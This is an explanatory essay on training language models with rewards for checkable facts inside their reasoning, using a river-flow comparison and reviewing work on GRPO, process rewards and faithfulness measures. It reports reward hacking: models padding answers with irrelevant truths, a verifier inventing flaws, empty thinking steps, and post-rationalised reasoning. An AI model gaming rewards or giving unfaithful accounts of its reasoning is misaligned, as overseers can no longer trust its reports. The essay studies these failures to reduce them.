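# Rewarding checkable facts inside otherwise unchecked AI reasoning

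## What is checked and what is left unchecked

A language model usually writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers a hard question. Developers can improve this text by scoring it and training the model towards higher scores, but a computer can reliably score only some of the sentences. It can redo a sum, look up a quoted figure or check a chess position with an engine. The step from those facts to a conclusion is much harder to score. Several training schemes therefore reward the checkable facts without scoring the reasoning between them, in the hope that the reasoning improves too.

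A question about rivers shows the split. Which carries more water, the Ohio or the Columbia? Iseri and Langbein (1974), in *Large Rivers of the United States*, tabulated the average flow of both over 1941–70 for the US Geological Survey. A model with access to their figures might write this:

| | Sentence in the chain of thought | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Ohio averages 257,200 cubic feet per second at Metropolis, Illinois. | Yes, by looking it up |
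| 2 | The Columbia averages 189,000 cubic feet per second at The Dalles, Oregon. | Yes, by looking it up |
| 3 | At 0.0283 cubic metres to the cubic foot, that is about 7,279 against 5,349 cubic metres per second. | Yes, by arithmetic |
| 4 | Both gauges stand on the lower river, so the two figures are comparable. | No rule tests the "so" |
| 5 | The Ohio therefore carries more water. | Only against an answer key |

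Sentences 1 to 3 are true, but the chain goes wrong at sentence 4. Gauges are rarely right at the mouth of a large river, and these two miss very different amounts of water. The gauge at Metropolis measures almost all of the Ohio's flow, while the Columbia gains another 73,000 cubic feet per second, more than a quarter of its final flow, between The Dalles and the Pacific. Iseri and Langbein put the flow at the mouth at 262,000 cubic feet per second for the Columbia and 258,000 for the Ohio, so the Columbia is the larger river, contrary to the chain's answer.

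The order reverses again with a different set of years. *Largest Rivers in the United States* (Kammerer, 1990), which relies mostly on records for 1951–80, puts the Ohio ahead at the mouth by 281,000 to 265,000. A grader would mark the chain correct using the 1990 fact sheet as its answer key and wrong using the 1974 figures, although the comparison in sentence 4 is equally bad in both cases.

Sentences 1 to 3 are checked claims if something tests them and the result affects the model's reward. Sentence 4 is an unchecked inference. An answer depends on certain steps, and coverage is the share of those steps that a scheme checks. The answer here depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4, but not on the conversion in sentence 3. Coverage is therefore two thirds, but the unchecked step, sentence 4, decides the answer.

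### Rewards and checkers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer, here "the Ohio", matches the key. A process reward depends on intermediate steps, so it could give credit for sentences 1 to 3 regardless of the key.

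The checker is whatever does the testing, and some checkers are much more reliable than others. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a programmatic check, which applies a fixed rule, from a process reward model, which is a second neural network trained to predict whether a step is right. A process reward model can score sentence 4, but the score is only a prediction, and the model being trained will learn to exploit its errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the checker rewards plausible-looking steps, the model being trained may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

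Many of these schemes turn scores into training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each response against other responses to the same question. The model answers one question *G* times, the checker gives the responses rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and the algorithm computes for each response an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

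A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, with limits on how far a single update can move the model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 16 responses per question to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If four of the 16 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A single right response among 16 gets about +3.87, even if it was a lucky guess. Under an outcome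 reward, every word of a response shares the same advantage, so training strengthens the sound look-up and the bad comparison together.

### Why check only part of the reasoning

Outcome reward is appealing because scoring an answer takes only one comparison. Guo and colleagues used it for mathematics, coding and logic problems, adding only a reward for format and leaving the content of the reasoning unconstrained. The training raised the accuracy of their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 school mathematics competition.

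An outcome reward also gives full marks to right answers reached by bad reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about two pairs of magnets. The model picked the correct option, but in its reasoning it described the first pair as attracting, with a north pole facing a south pole. The picture showed two south poles facing each other, which repel.

Correct answers often come with flawed reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a language model look for unsound steps in mathematics solutions that reached the right answer. It flagged 20–40% of the correct solutions from three different models. When the researchers then trained one model with outcome reward, its accuracy climbed steadily while the flagged share stayed near 30%. These percentages are rough, because the judge was itself a model, and several other judges the team tested flagged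 minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. Treating flagged solutions as wrong during training eventually led to higher competition scores, which is better evidence that the flaws matter. Progress was slower at first, apparently because a model that cannot yet solve a problem properly still learns something from shortcuts. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found that outcome reward can make the written reasoning worse even as accuracy rises.

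The natural remedy is to mark every step, as researchers have done in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers gave similar rates of wrong answers on school problems. But among the correctly answered solutions, at least 12.4% contained errors in the steps after reinforcement learning on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% for the best method that used feedback on steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on those labels picked out correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers.

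Few subjects can support that much labelling. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several methods that need less. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a given step many times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. OmegaPRM does the same thing faster by using tree search. LeanPRM itself gets its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These methods all need a known answer or a formal language, which mathematics has and most subjects lack. Rating by continuation would also do badly on the rivers example. With the 1990 fact sheet as the answer key, sentence 4 would score very well, because nearly every continuation from it ends in "the Ohio".

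Guo and colleagues tried a process reward model while developing DeepSeek-R1 and gave it up. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. They also concluded that using a model as the judge inevitably leads to reward hacking, where the trained model finds responses that score well without being good. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that judge models, statistical measures of the model's uncertainty, and rules that matched intermediate values all failed to give a useful training signal in experiments with three sizes of model and two datasets. Matching intermediate values by rule is a form of partial checking, so an exact check that takes little compute does not guarantee a useful training signal.

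Marking whole arguments is possible where experts agree on what a good one looks like. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used grades from mathematicians to train a verifier that scores complete proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then used the verifier to train a proof writer, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The verifier's own reasoning went unchecked at first, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. The team then trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed, which raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1. For the hardest problems, they ran 64 verification passes on each candidate proof. A developer training a model on history or medical questions would need a comparable supply of expert grades, and the experts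 would have to agree more than they usually do.

Many questions also have no final answer that a machine can compare with a key. In a proof, for example, the derivation is the answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks in which a model acts through software, all of which can have several acceptable results. They also point out that human marking gets more expensive as chains of thought grow longer, and that near the limit of expert knowledge the markers may need a model's help to find errors. The river question belongs partly in this group because its answer depends on which years one averages. An outcome reward therefore has no firm answer to compare with, although the gauge readings can still be checked.

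Partial checking takes advantage of that. In a sample chain of thought from the chess scheme of Kim and colleagues, the model considers taking a pawn on f4 with a rook. It writes that the move is a capture, gives a likely continuation, and estimates that Black is about 3.20 pawns ahead with an 87.03% chance of winning. The model first learns to write in a fixed format, so a simple program can pick out each claim and compare it with the rules of chess or the output of the chess engine Stockfish. The scheme needs no hand labeling or judge model. Chess is easier to check than most subjects, though, because an engine can test almost every sentence. In the rivers example, the checker can test claims only up to the point where the reasoning starts to matter.

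### Anchor or decoration

Suppose, then, that a developer rewards sentences like 1 to 3 across thousands of questions. Does sentence 4 get better?

Rewarding checked claims might improve the unchecked reasoning if those claims work as anchors. An anchor is a checked claim that is true, bears on the conclusion and affects what the model concludes. A model that depends on accurate flow figures has the information it needs to notice that one gauge misses a quarter of its river. A checked claim is decoration if it is true and earns reward but does not affect the conclusion. Sentence 3 is probably decoration, because multiplying both flows by 0.0283 cannot change which is larger. Yet a scheme that rewards each verified claim equally would give it a third of the reward. A model trained under that scheme could raise its score by converting the flows into litres, then gallons, then acre-feet per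 year. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with learned judges, where models earn reward by writing long, empty intermediate steps.

Sentences 1 and 2 are harder to classify. They look like anchors because the conclusion follows them on the page, but a model that had already chosen the Ohio, based on a partly remembered ranking in its training data, could write the same words. It could also select true facts that support that answer. The gauge readings favour the Ohio and the 1941–70 flows at the mouth favour the Columbia, so a model can support either answer without writing a false number. A checker that tests each figure separately would give both versions full reward.

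Papers on this subject often discuss the problem as one of "faithfulness". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two meanings of the word. In older work on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it, while in work on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. A model can meet the first standard and fail the second, and a paper that reports improved "faithfulness" may have measured only one of them.

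*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Asked for the capital of Germany, the model answers Berlin and cites a document containing that answer. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have used what it learned in training and then found a document to attach, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases, so comparing the answer with the document cannot distinguish them. The paper reserves "citation faithfulness" for cases where the document supports the statement and also causally affected it.

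To avoid this confusion, we can use "source support" to mean that a document backs the claim attached to it, and "causal use" to mean that changing or removing the claim would change the model's answer. A program with the 1974 figures can instantly confirm source support for sentence 2. To test causal use, someone has to change the stated flow of the Columbia to 300,000 cubic feet per second, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still answers "the Ohio".

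## How a checked claim becomes a reward

A program that looks up the Columbia's flow produces a yes or a no for one sentence, but a training algorithm needs numbers that set how much to strengthen or weaken each part of a response. To produce those numbers, a developer has to find the claims, test them, combine the results with the score for the final answer, and decide which words the reward should apply to. The choices at each stage affect whether a model can raise its score just by adding easy facts.

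### Finding and testing the claims

The simplest way to find claims is to fix where they appear, as Kim and colleagues did in their chess scheme. Their first stage of training, on synthetic chains of thought, teaches the model only the format. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making true claims.

Free text usually needs a second model to split it into claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had a language model list the claims in an answer, ran web searches on them, and had the model judge whether the results supported each claim. They started from VeriScore, a tool that took about two minutes per response. Running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds, but the checker alone occupied 32 high-end GPUs. Their scheme checks only the finished answer, while *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar idea to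 the chain of thought, splitting it into sentences and comparing each with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model the whole response instead of splitting it into claims, and had the model look for any contradiction with some retrieved documents. This checked responses two to four times as fast as going claim by claim.

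The checker also needs a rule for claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. If it counts them as false, a true claim loses reward whenever the search misses the right page. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried counting only contradicted claims as false. This reduced these errors, but the model learned to write true statements that were less relevant to the question.

### Combining the scores

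Most schemes add the claim scores to the score for the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here *r*ₖ is the score of claim *k*, usually between 0 and 1, *w*ₖ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The number λ sets how much the claims count relative to the answer. Kim and colleagues add a reward for correct format to this formula, and they shift the weights during training towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong.

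There are three common ways to fill in the sum:

- **Share of true claims.** Every claim gets the same weight, so three true claims out of four score 0.75.
- **All-or-nothing.** The response scores 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise.
- **Weighted sum.** Some claims count for more than others. In the rivers example, a developer could give the gauge readings most of the weight and the unit conversion almost none, but would have to know in advance which claims matter.

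Suppose a model answers one question four times. Responses A and B reach the right answer, while C and D do not. All the checked claims in A and C are true, compared with one in four in B and half in D. Each response earns 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus λ = 0.5 times its share of true claims, so the rewards for A to D are 1.5, 1.125, 0.5 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.844 and their standard deviation is 0.495, which gives the GRPO advantages in the fourth column.

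| Response | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward after B adds two truisms | Advantage after B adds two truisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 1.5 | +1.33 | 1.5 | +1.21 |
| B | Right | 1.125 | +0.57 | 1.25 | +0.73 |
| C | Wrong | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.73 |
| D | Wrong | 0.25 | −1.20 | 0.25 | −1.21 |

Under outcome reward alone, A and B would each get +1, and C and D would each get −1. The claim reward separates them in a sensible order. But suppose B also included the claims that the Ohio is a river and that Illinois is in the United States. Three of its six claims would then be true, so its reward would rise to 1.25 and its advantage to +0.73, although its reasoning would be no better. A's advantage would fall even though A had not changed, because GRPO scores each response relative to the others.

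An all-or-nothing rule would stop this. Three of B's claims would still be false, so it would score 0 for its claims however many truisms it added. A fixed format with no room for extra claims can also stop it.

Padding of this kind occurred in an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. A model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward for accuracy was *F*/(*T* + 1), where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The added 1 avoids division by zero, but it also lets a response score higher by adding supported claims even when all its claims are already supported. For example, a response with four supported claims out of four scores 0.80, while one with six out of six scores 0.86.

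Training on this reward alone raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised the share to 74.5% and lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. To keep the checked facts relevant, the team had to have a model judge whether each answer was better than the original model's. This fixed most of the problem, bringing the preference rate to 54.4% with 68.1% of claims supported.

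Chen, Asai and colleagues compared a share-of-claims reward with an all-or-nothing one. In long answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, the proportion of false claims fell from 61.9% to 40.6% with the share reward and to 37.5% with all-or-nothing. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general quality. The score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the share reward but only to 53.9 with all-or-nothing. The model trained on the share reward wrote vaguer text and included true but irrelevant statements.

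The comparison is not fully controlled, because the all-or-nothing checker also read the response as a whole and looked for contradictions rather than support. When the researchers kept the claim-by-claim checker but converted its score to pass or fail at a 50% threshold, quality still suffered. But that threshold leaves plenty of room for padding, so we can't infer how a strict claim-by-claim rule would do.

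Under an all-or-nothing reward, the safest response says very little. In the same experiments, the model began to give very short, uninformative answers when the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model. The results were much better with a stronger penalty. The number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number that were correct hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

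### Balancing claims against the answer

In the formula above, any λ below 1 guarantees that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, regardless of the claims. Under GRPO, however, a small λ does not always keep the claims' influence small. If all the responses to a question are right, or all are wrong, the answer score cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean, and λ cancels out when it divides by the standard deviation. For example, four right answers with claim shares of 1, 1, 1 and 0.75 get advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73 whether λ is 0.5 or 0.01. On questions that a model always gets right, the claims therefore determine the whole update. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so λ still scales the claims' effect on the update.

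In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem when they rewarded mathematics models for correct answers and for keeping responses under a length limit. The models earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 training steps, while their accuracy dropped. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With ordinary GRPO, this raised one model's accuracy on a school mathematics competition from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong responses also rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

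Those experiments did not involve factual claims, but a claim reward could well dominate in the same way, because true statements are often easier to produce than right answers. The same remedy would give C and D nothing for their true claims. It would also remove the signal from questions that the model always gets wrong, where a reward for partial progress seems most useful.

### Steps that no check applies to

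Every scheme also has to decide how to handle inferences, such as "so the two figures are comparable". Kim and colleagues leave out any type of claim that doesn't apply to a given response and average the scores for the rest. A reasoning chain with three true facts and one bad inference then gets full marks for its claims.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* scores a sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 (neutral) if it does neither, as with "Wait" or "Aha". The claim score is the average over all sentences, so neutral ones still dilute it. Three supported sentences score 1, but adding an inference that the evidence doesn't settle lowers the score to 0.75, even if the inference is good. In principle, this encourages a model to skip its reasoning and list facts. In the paper's experiments, responses were about as long as under ordinary GRPO, so the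 models at least did not drastically shorten their reasoning.

A third option is to penalise steps that contain nothing to check. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) does this for agents, which are models that take a series of actions such as running commands. One set of its rules can only subtract reward, for example when an agent repeats a command, prints constant text, or takes a step, other than the last, that contains only reasoning. Because these rules never add reward, an agent can't gain reward from them by taking extra steps. The drawback is that an agent loses reward for stopping to think without acting.

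### The plug-and-play verifier

The scheme in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) shows all of these choices together. It has separate checkers for four kinds of task, and each passes scores to the training algorithm in the same format, so a developer can swap one checker for another without changing the training. For code, the checker reruns the agent's tests and compares the results with its records. For mathematics, it looks for numerical equalities and tests whether they hold.

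The question-answering checker works on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question asks which 2014 animated film features a song by the British singer Leah McFall. In the paper's illustration, the agent finds a passage about her song "Home" and then searches for the film named in the passage, *The Book of Life*. The agent attaches a "certificate" to this second search, containing the passage, a sentence quoted from it and the film's title. The checker tests whether the quoted sentence is in the passage and whether the title matches the search. It checks the final answer the same way. Neither test checks whether the film is animated or came out in 2014.

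Xu and colleagues exclude steps with no applicable check, such as the first search, which needs no certificate. A check scores 0 if it fails or if its required evidence is missing. If a response contains nothing to check, its whole claim reward is 0, so an agent can't get full marks by avoiding checkable statements.

The paper's mathematics example shows how much this can leave unchecked. An arithmetic progression of integers starts at 4 and includes 24 and 34, and the problem is to find the sum of the tenth terms of all such progressions. The common difference must divide both 20 and 30, so it is 1, 2, 5 or 10, and the answer is 4 × 4 + 9 × 18 = 178. The checker confirms four equalities, including 1 + 2 + 5 + 10 = 18. It does not check the divisibility argument, the completeness of the list or the formula for the tenth term. If a model left out the 10, it would write 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 and 4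 × 3 + 9 × 8 = 84, and every equality would pass even though the answer was wrong.

Xu and colleagues combine the scores by giving the answer a weight of *w* and the checks a weight of 1 − *w*, which is equivalent to λ = (1 − *w*)/*w*. The first 50 of 500 training updates use only the answer score. After that, the program draws *w* at random between 0 and 1 for each question. When *w* is below 0.5, which happens about half the time, a wrong answer that passes every check scores higher than a right answer that fails them all.

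The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model, in per cent, before training and after training with three different rewards.

| Test | Untrained | Answer only | Answer and judge model | Answer and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 46.78 | 57.73 | 58.28 | 60.18 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.47 | 47.96 | 48.72 | 49.57 |
| MATH-Vision (mathematics with pictures) | 30.13 | 33.22 | 35.20 | 34.54 |
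| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 26.67 | 33.33 | 36.67 | 40.00 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 50.00 | 52.50 | 53.33 | 55.83 |

Adding checks beat answer-only training on all five tests, and did so again with a 9-billion-parameter model. The HotpotQA result is the most convincing, because the test has 7,405 questions and the gain was almost the same, 2.5 points, under a different training algorithm. The AIME results are much weaker evidence, because each competition has only 30 problems and the gain on AIME 2025 amounts to two more correct answers. All the training runs used the same random seed, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

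In another experiment, Xu and colleagues left out the answer reward and rewarded the model only for finding the supporting facts that human annotators had marked, which is a better signal than the researchers' own checker gives. Accuracy reached 47.27%, barely above the untrained model's 46.78%. Combining the same evidence reward with the answer reward gave 61.40%. So rewarding the right facts did almost nothing for the model's answers by itself, but it helped when combined with the answer reward.

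### Which words get the credit

Once a response has a reward, the algorithm has to apply it to particular words. Ordinary GRPO gives every word in the response the same advantage. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on this problem, Zhang (2026) points out that it gets worse as tasks get longer. An agent may take more than 100 turns, and one bad tool call at turn 3 then gives dozens of good later actions the same penalty. In the four-response example, response C made only true claims, but its advantage of −0.69 would make all of them less likely.

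Xu and colleagues assign credit by step. Each step's return is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, and the algorithm compares it with the returns of other responses at the same step to calculate an advantage. A check that passes at step 2 therefore adds to the returns for steps 1 and 2 but not step 3. Every word within a step gets the same advantage, so an unchecked inference gets as much credit as a checked quotation beside it.

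*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* sets the advantage for each token, the word fragments that models read and write. It gives every token the advantage of the whole response, then flips the sign in any sentence where the result of the check conflicts with that sign. In C, the true claims would get +0.69 instead of −0.69. In B, the one true claim would keep its +0.57, while the three false ones would get −0.57 if the evidence contradicted them. In training, this method did better than GRPO with the same reward and no flipping, both in mathematics and in detecting false answers.

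Unchecked inferences keep the sign of the whole response, though, so a bad inference in B would still get +0.57. Flipping the sign could also encourage more padding. If the evidence supported a truism, the model would get positive credit for it even in a response with a wrong answer.

### Other ways to score a step

A learned model's score for a step, whether from a process reward model or a judge, is easy to confuse with a check of a claim. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the judge did slightly better than the checks on mathematics with pictures, where the checks tested only things like whether the agent had cropped the image as it said. But Zhang classes such scores as predictions unless someone has calibrated them against what happens when a step changes.

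Learned scores can fail in the same way as a count of true claims. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for the sum of its step scores and learned to write only thinking steps, without solving the problem. The paper replaces the sum with the lowest step score. If each score is either 0 or 1, this is the same as the all-or-nothing rule.

The other kind of reward, like Math-Shepherd's, measures whether a step makes the right answer more likely. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, call their version VSRM. It splits the chain of thought near words such as "so", "however" and "wait", cuts the text off at each split, and has the model answer several times from there. The reward for a step is the change in the success rate:

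$$d_i = A_i - A_{i-1}$$

where *A*ᵢ is the share of right answers after step *i*. If the model succeeds in 25% of attempts before a step and 75% after it, the step earns +0.5. Many steps change nothing by themselves, so VSRM looks a few steps ahead for the next clear change and gives the earlier step a discounted part of it.

The main benefit was shorter reasoning. On 500 mathematics problems, the average response from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 4,960 to 2,400 tokens, while accuracy stayed about the same (82.2% compared with 82.4%). Some tasks allow a more direct measurement. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses problems that a conventional program can solve from any intermediate state, so the program can score each action without generating extra attempts.

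Yue and colleagues call their reward "verifiable" because a rule can compare each final answer with the key, but VSRM never tests whether a step is true. If the answer key were based on the 1974 figures, a step giving the Columbia's correct flow at The Dalles would probably earn a negative reward, because it makes the Ohio look larger, which contradicts the key.

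## How to tell an anchor from decoration

A checker with the 1974 figures can confirm that the Columbia's flow at its mouth is 262,000 cubic feet per second, but this does not show whether the claim is an anchor or decoration.

### True, relevant and used

An anchor must be true and relevant to the conclusion, meaning that a careful reasoner would have to take it into account, and the model must use it. Anyone with the right references can determine whether a claim is true and relevant, because that depends only on the subject. Whether the claim is used also depends on the model, so two models can write the same sentence when only one of them uses it.

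| Claim about the two rivers | True? | Bears on the answer? | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Columbia's flow at the mouth is 262,000. The model answers "the Ohio" if someone lowers the figure. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same claim, from a model that had settled on the Columbia before looking it up. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both flows again, in cubic metres. | Yes | No | No |
| The Ohio runs past Pittsburgh, Cincinnati and Louisville. The model treats big cities as a sign of a big river. | Yes | No | Yes |
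| The Columbia's flow is 26,200. The model has dropped a digit and concludes that the Ohio is larger. | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the first row is an anchor. The second is the pattern behind post-rationalised citations.

True claims that don't bear on the conclusion are common even in arithmetic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined school mathematics problems for which a program can check the whole chain of thought exactly. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid chains passed every check of syntax and arithmetic, and failed only because their steps did not match how the problem's quantities depend on each other. For instance, a model might correctly add 12 and 5 when the problem calls for 12 and 7, and a checker that tests only sums would reward that step. Similarly, a model can crop a picture exactly as described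 and still miss the object in question.

The claim in the fourth row is neither an anchor nor decoration, because it affects the answer but shouldn't. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when a small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Reasoning that mentioned facts unrelated to the job, such as that a candidate spoke English and Spanish, often made an interview less likely. Those facts would pass a test of causal use.

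### Hard cases

Suppose a model quotes the Columbia's flow at the mouth as 262,000 and also calculates it by adding 73,000 to the 189,000 at The Dalles. If someone lowers only the quoted figure or only the 189,000, the model can still use the other to conclude that the Columbia's flow exceeds the Ohio's 258,000. Each claim looks like decoration when tested alone, but changing both would flip the answer. It seems more sensible to count both as anchors, since each would matter if the other were wrong.

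A fact that confirms an answer already reached is harder still to classify. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before their reasoning ends, and that the later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measured the share of steps one can cut from the end of a correct chain without losing the answer. This share exceeded 60% for all four models on both sets of mathematics problems, though it was lower on harder problems.

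Some of that surplus text is checking, and a check that passes isn't supposed to change the answer. Testing whether a model would act on a check therefore requires an error for it to find. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced errors by changing numbers in the earlier steps and left a correct self-check in place. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer. When it ignored the check and gave the wrong answer, the check was decoration.

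The wording of a check is weak evidence of whether it is an anchor or decoration. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two self-checks from one solution to a geometry problem. The first, on whether the model had misread the problem, did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. The second, on whether it had misplaced a point, uncovered a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

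Other facts help the reader but not the model. The conversion to cubic metres helps someone who thinks in metric units, and defining a variable makes a proof easier to follow. A developer who wants reasoning that people can audit may have good reason to reward such claims, but shouldn't expect this to improve the model's inferences.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, separate usefulness to the model from usefulness to a reader with two measures. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), works by interruption. The researchers cut the chain of thought after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with the full chain. CIR is the average distance between those probabilities and the final one:

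$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *p*ₖ is the probability of the answer after *k* tokens, and *p*_T is its probability after all of them. Bernoulli(*p*) is a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. JS is 0 when the two probabilities match and, measured in bits, reaches 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. A CIR near 0 means the model would have given the same answer without its reasoning.

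CIR also depends on when the answer becomes likely. Suppose the probability of "the Columbia" is 0.2 at first and 0.95 at the end, which gives a divergence of about 0.48 bits. If the probability jumps after the first fifth of the reasoning, only the cuts in that fifth contribute and CIR is about 0.10. If it jumps on the last word, CIR is about 0.48. The answer depended equally on the reasoning in both cases, but the second chain scores five times as high.

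The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning alone leads a reader to an answer. A program deletes the stated answer from the chain of thought. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, works out the answer twice, once from the question and the reasoning and once from the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, because a chain can pass without containing every necessary step. A chain that points clearly to a wrong answer can also pass.

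They used both measures to track Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, through training with outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically marked puzzles and mathematics problems. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. These results show that outcome reward often fails to prevent models from ignoring their reasoning, but not that it generally causes them to, since each measure fell on fewer than half the tasks. In one extreme case, another small model's entire reasoning on a logic puzzle became "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

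To test whether low scores meant that the reasoning did nothing, Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, accuracy differed by only about 5 percentage points on average. Where either measure had ended high, the model that reasoned did better by 18 points. This is good evidence that the measures together detect something real, but it concerns the chain of thought as a whole. A chain can have a high CIR because of one decisive inference, even if every checked claim in it is decoration.

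Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. They also rose on the hardest level of a set of competition math problems, where CIR went from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Models may learn to use their reasoning when they can't do well without it.

### Turning the measures into rewards

Yu and colleagues then added each measure to the outcome reward:

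$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$$

They got the best trade-off with α and β set to 1, and saved computation by cutting the chain at every tenth of its length rather than at every token. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and the chains contained more concrete steps and calculations. The models depended more on what they wrote, but their accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone, including in three further runs of the CIR version.

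Showing the model good reasoning first did more. On eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, the researchers trained the model on step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. With 64 solutions, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Without the solutions, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. It generally finished higher the more solutions the model had seen, reaching up to 63%. The solutions gave the model a method, which the extra rewards can't do because they only strengthen reasoning it already produces by chance.

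The CIR reward seems easy to game, because the formula favours an answer that becomes likely late. Reasoning scores well if it reveals little until the end, or if its ending couldn't be predicted from the earlier text. Leaving the answer out of the text wouldn't be enough, since the test forces an answer at every cut and a model that already knows the answer could still give it.
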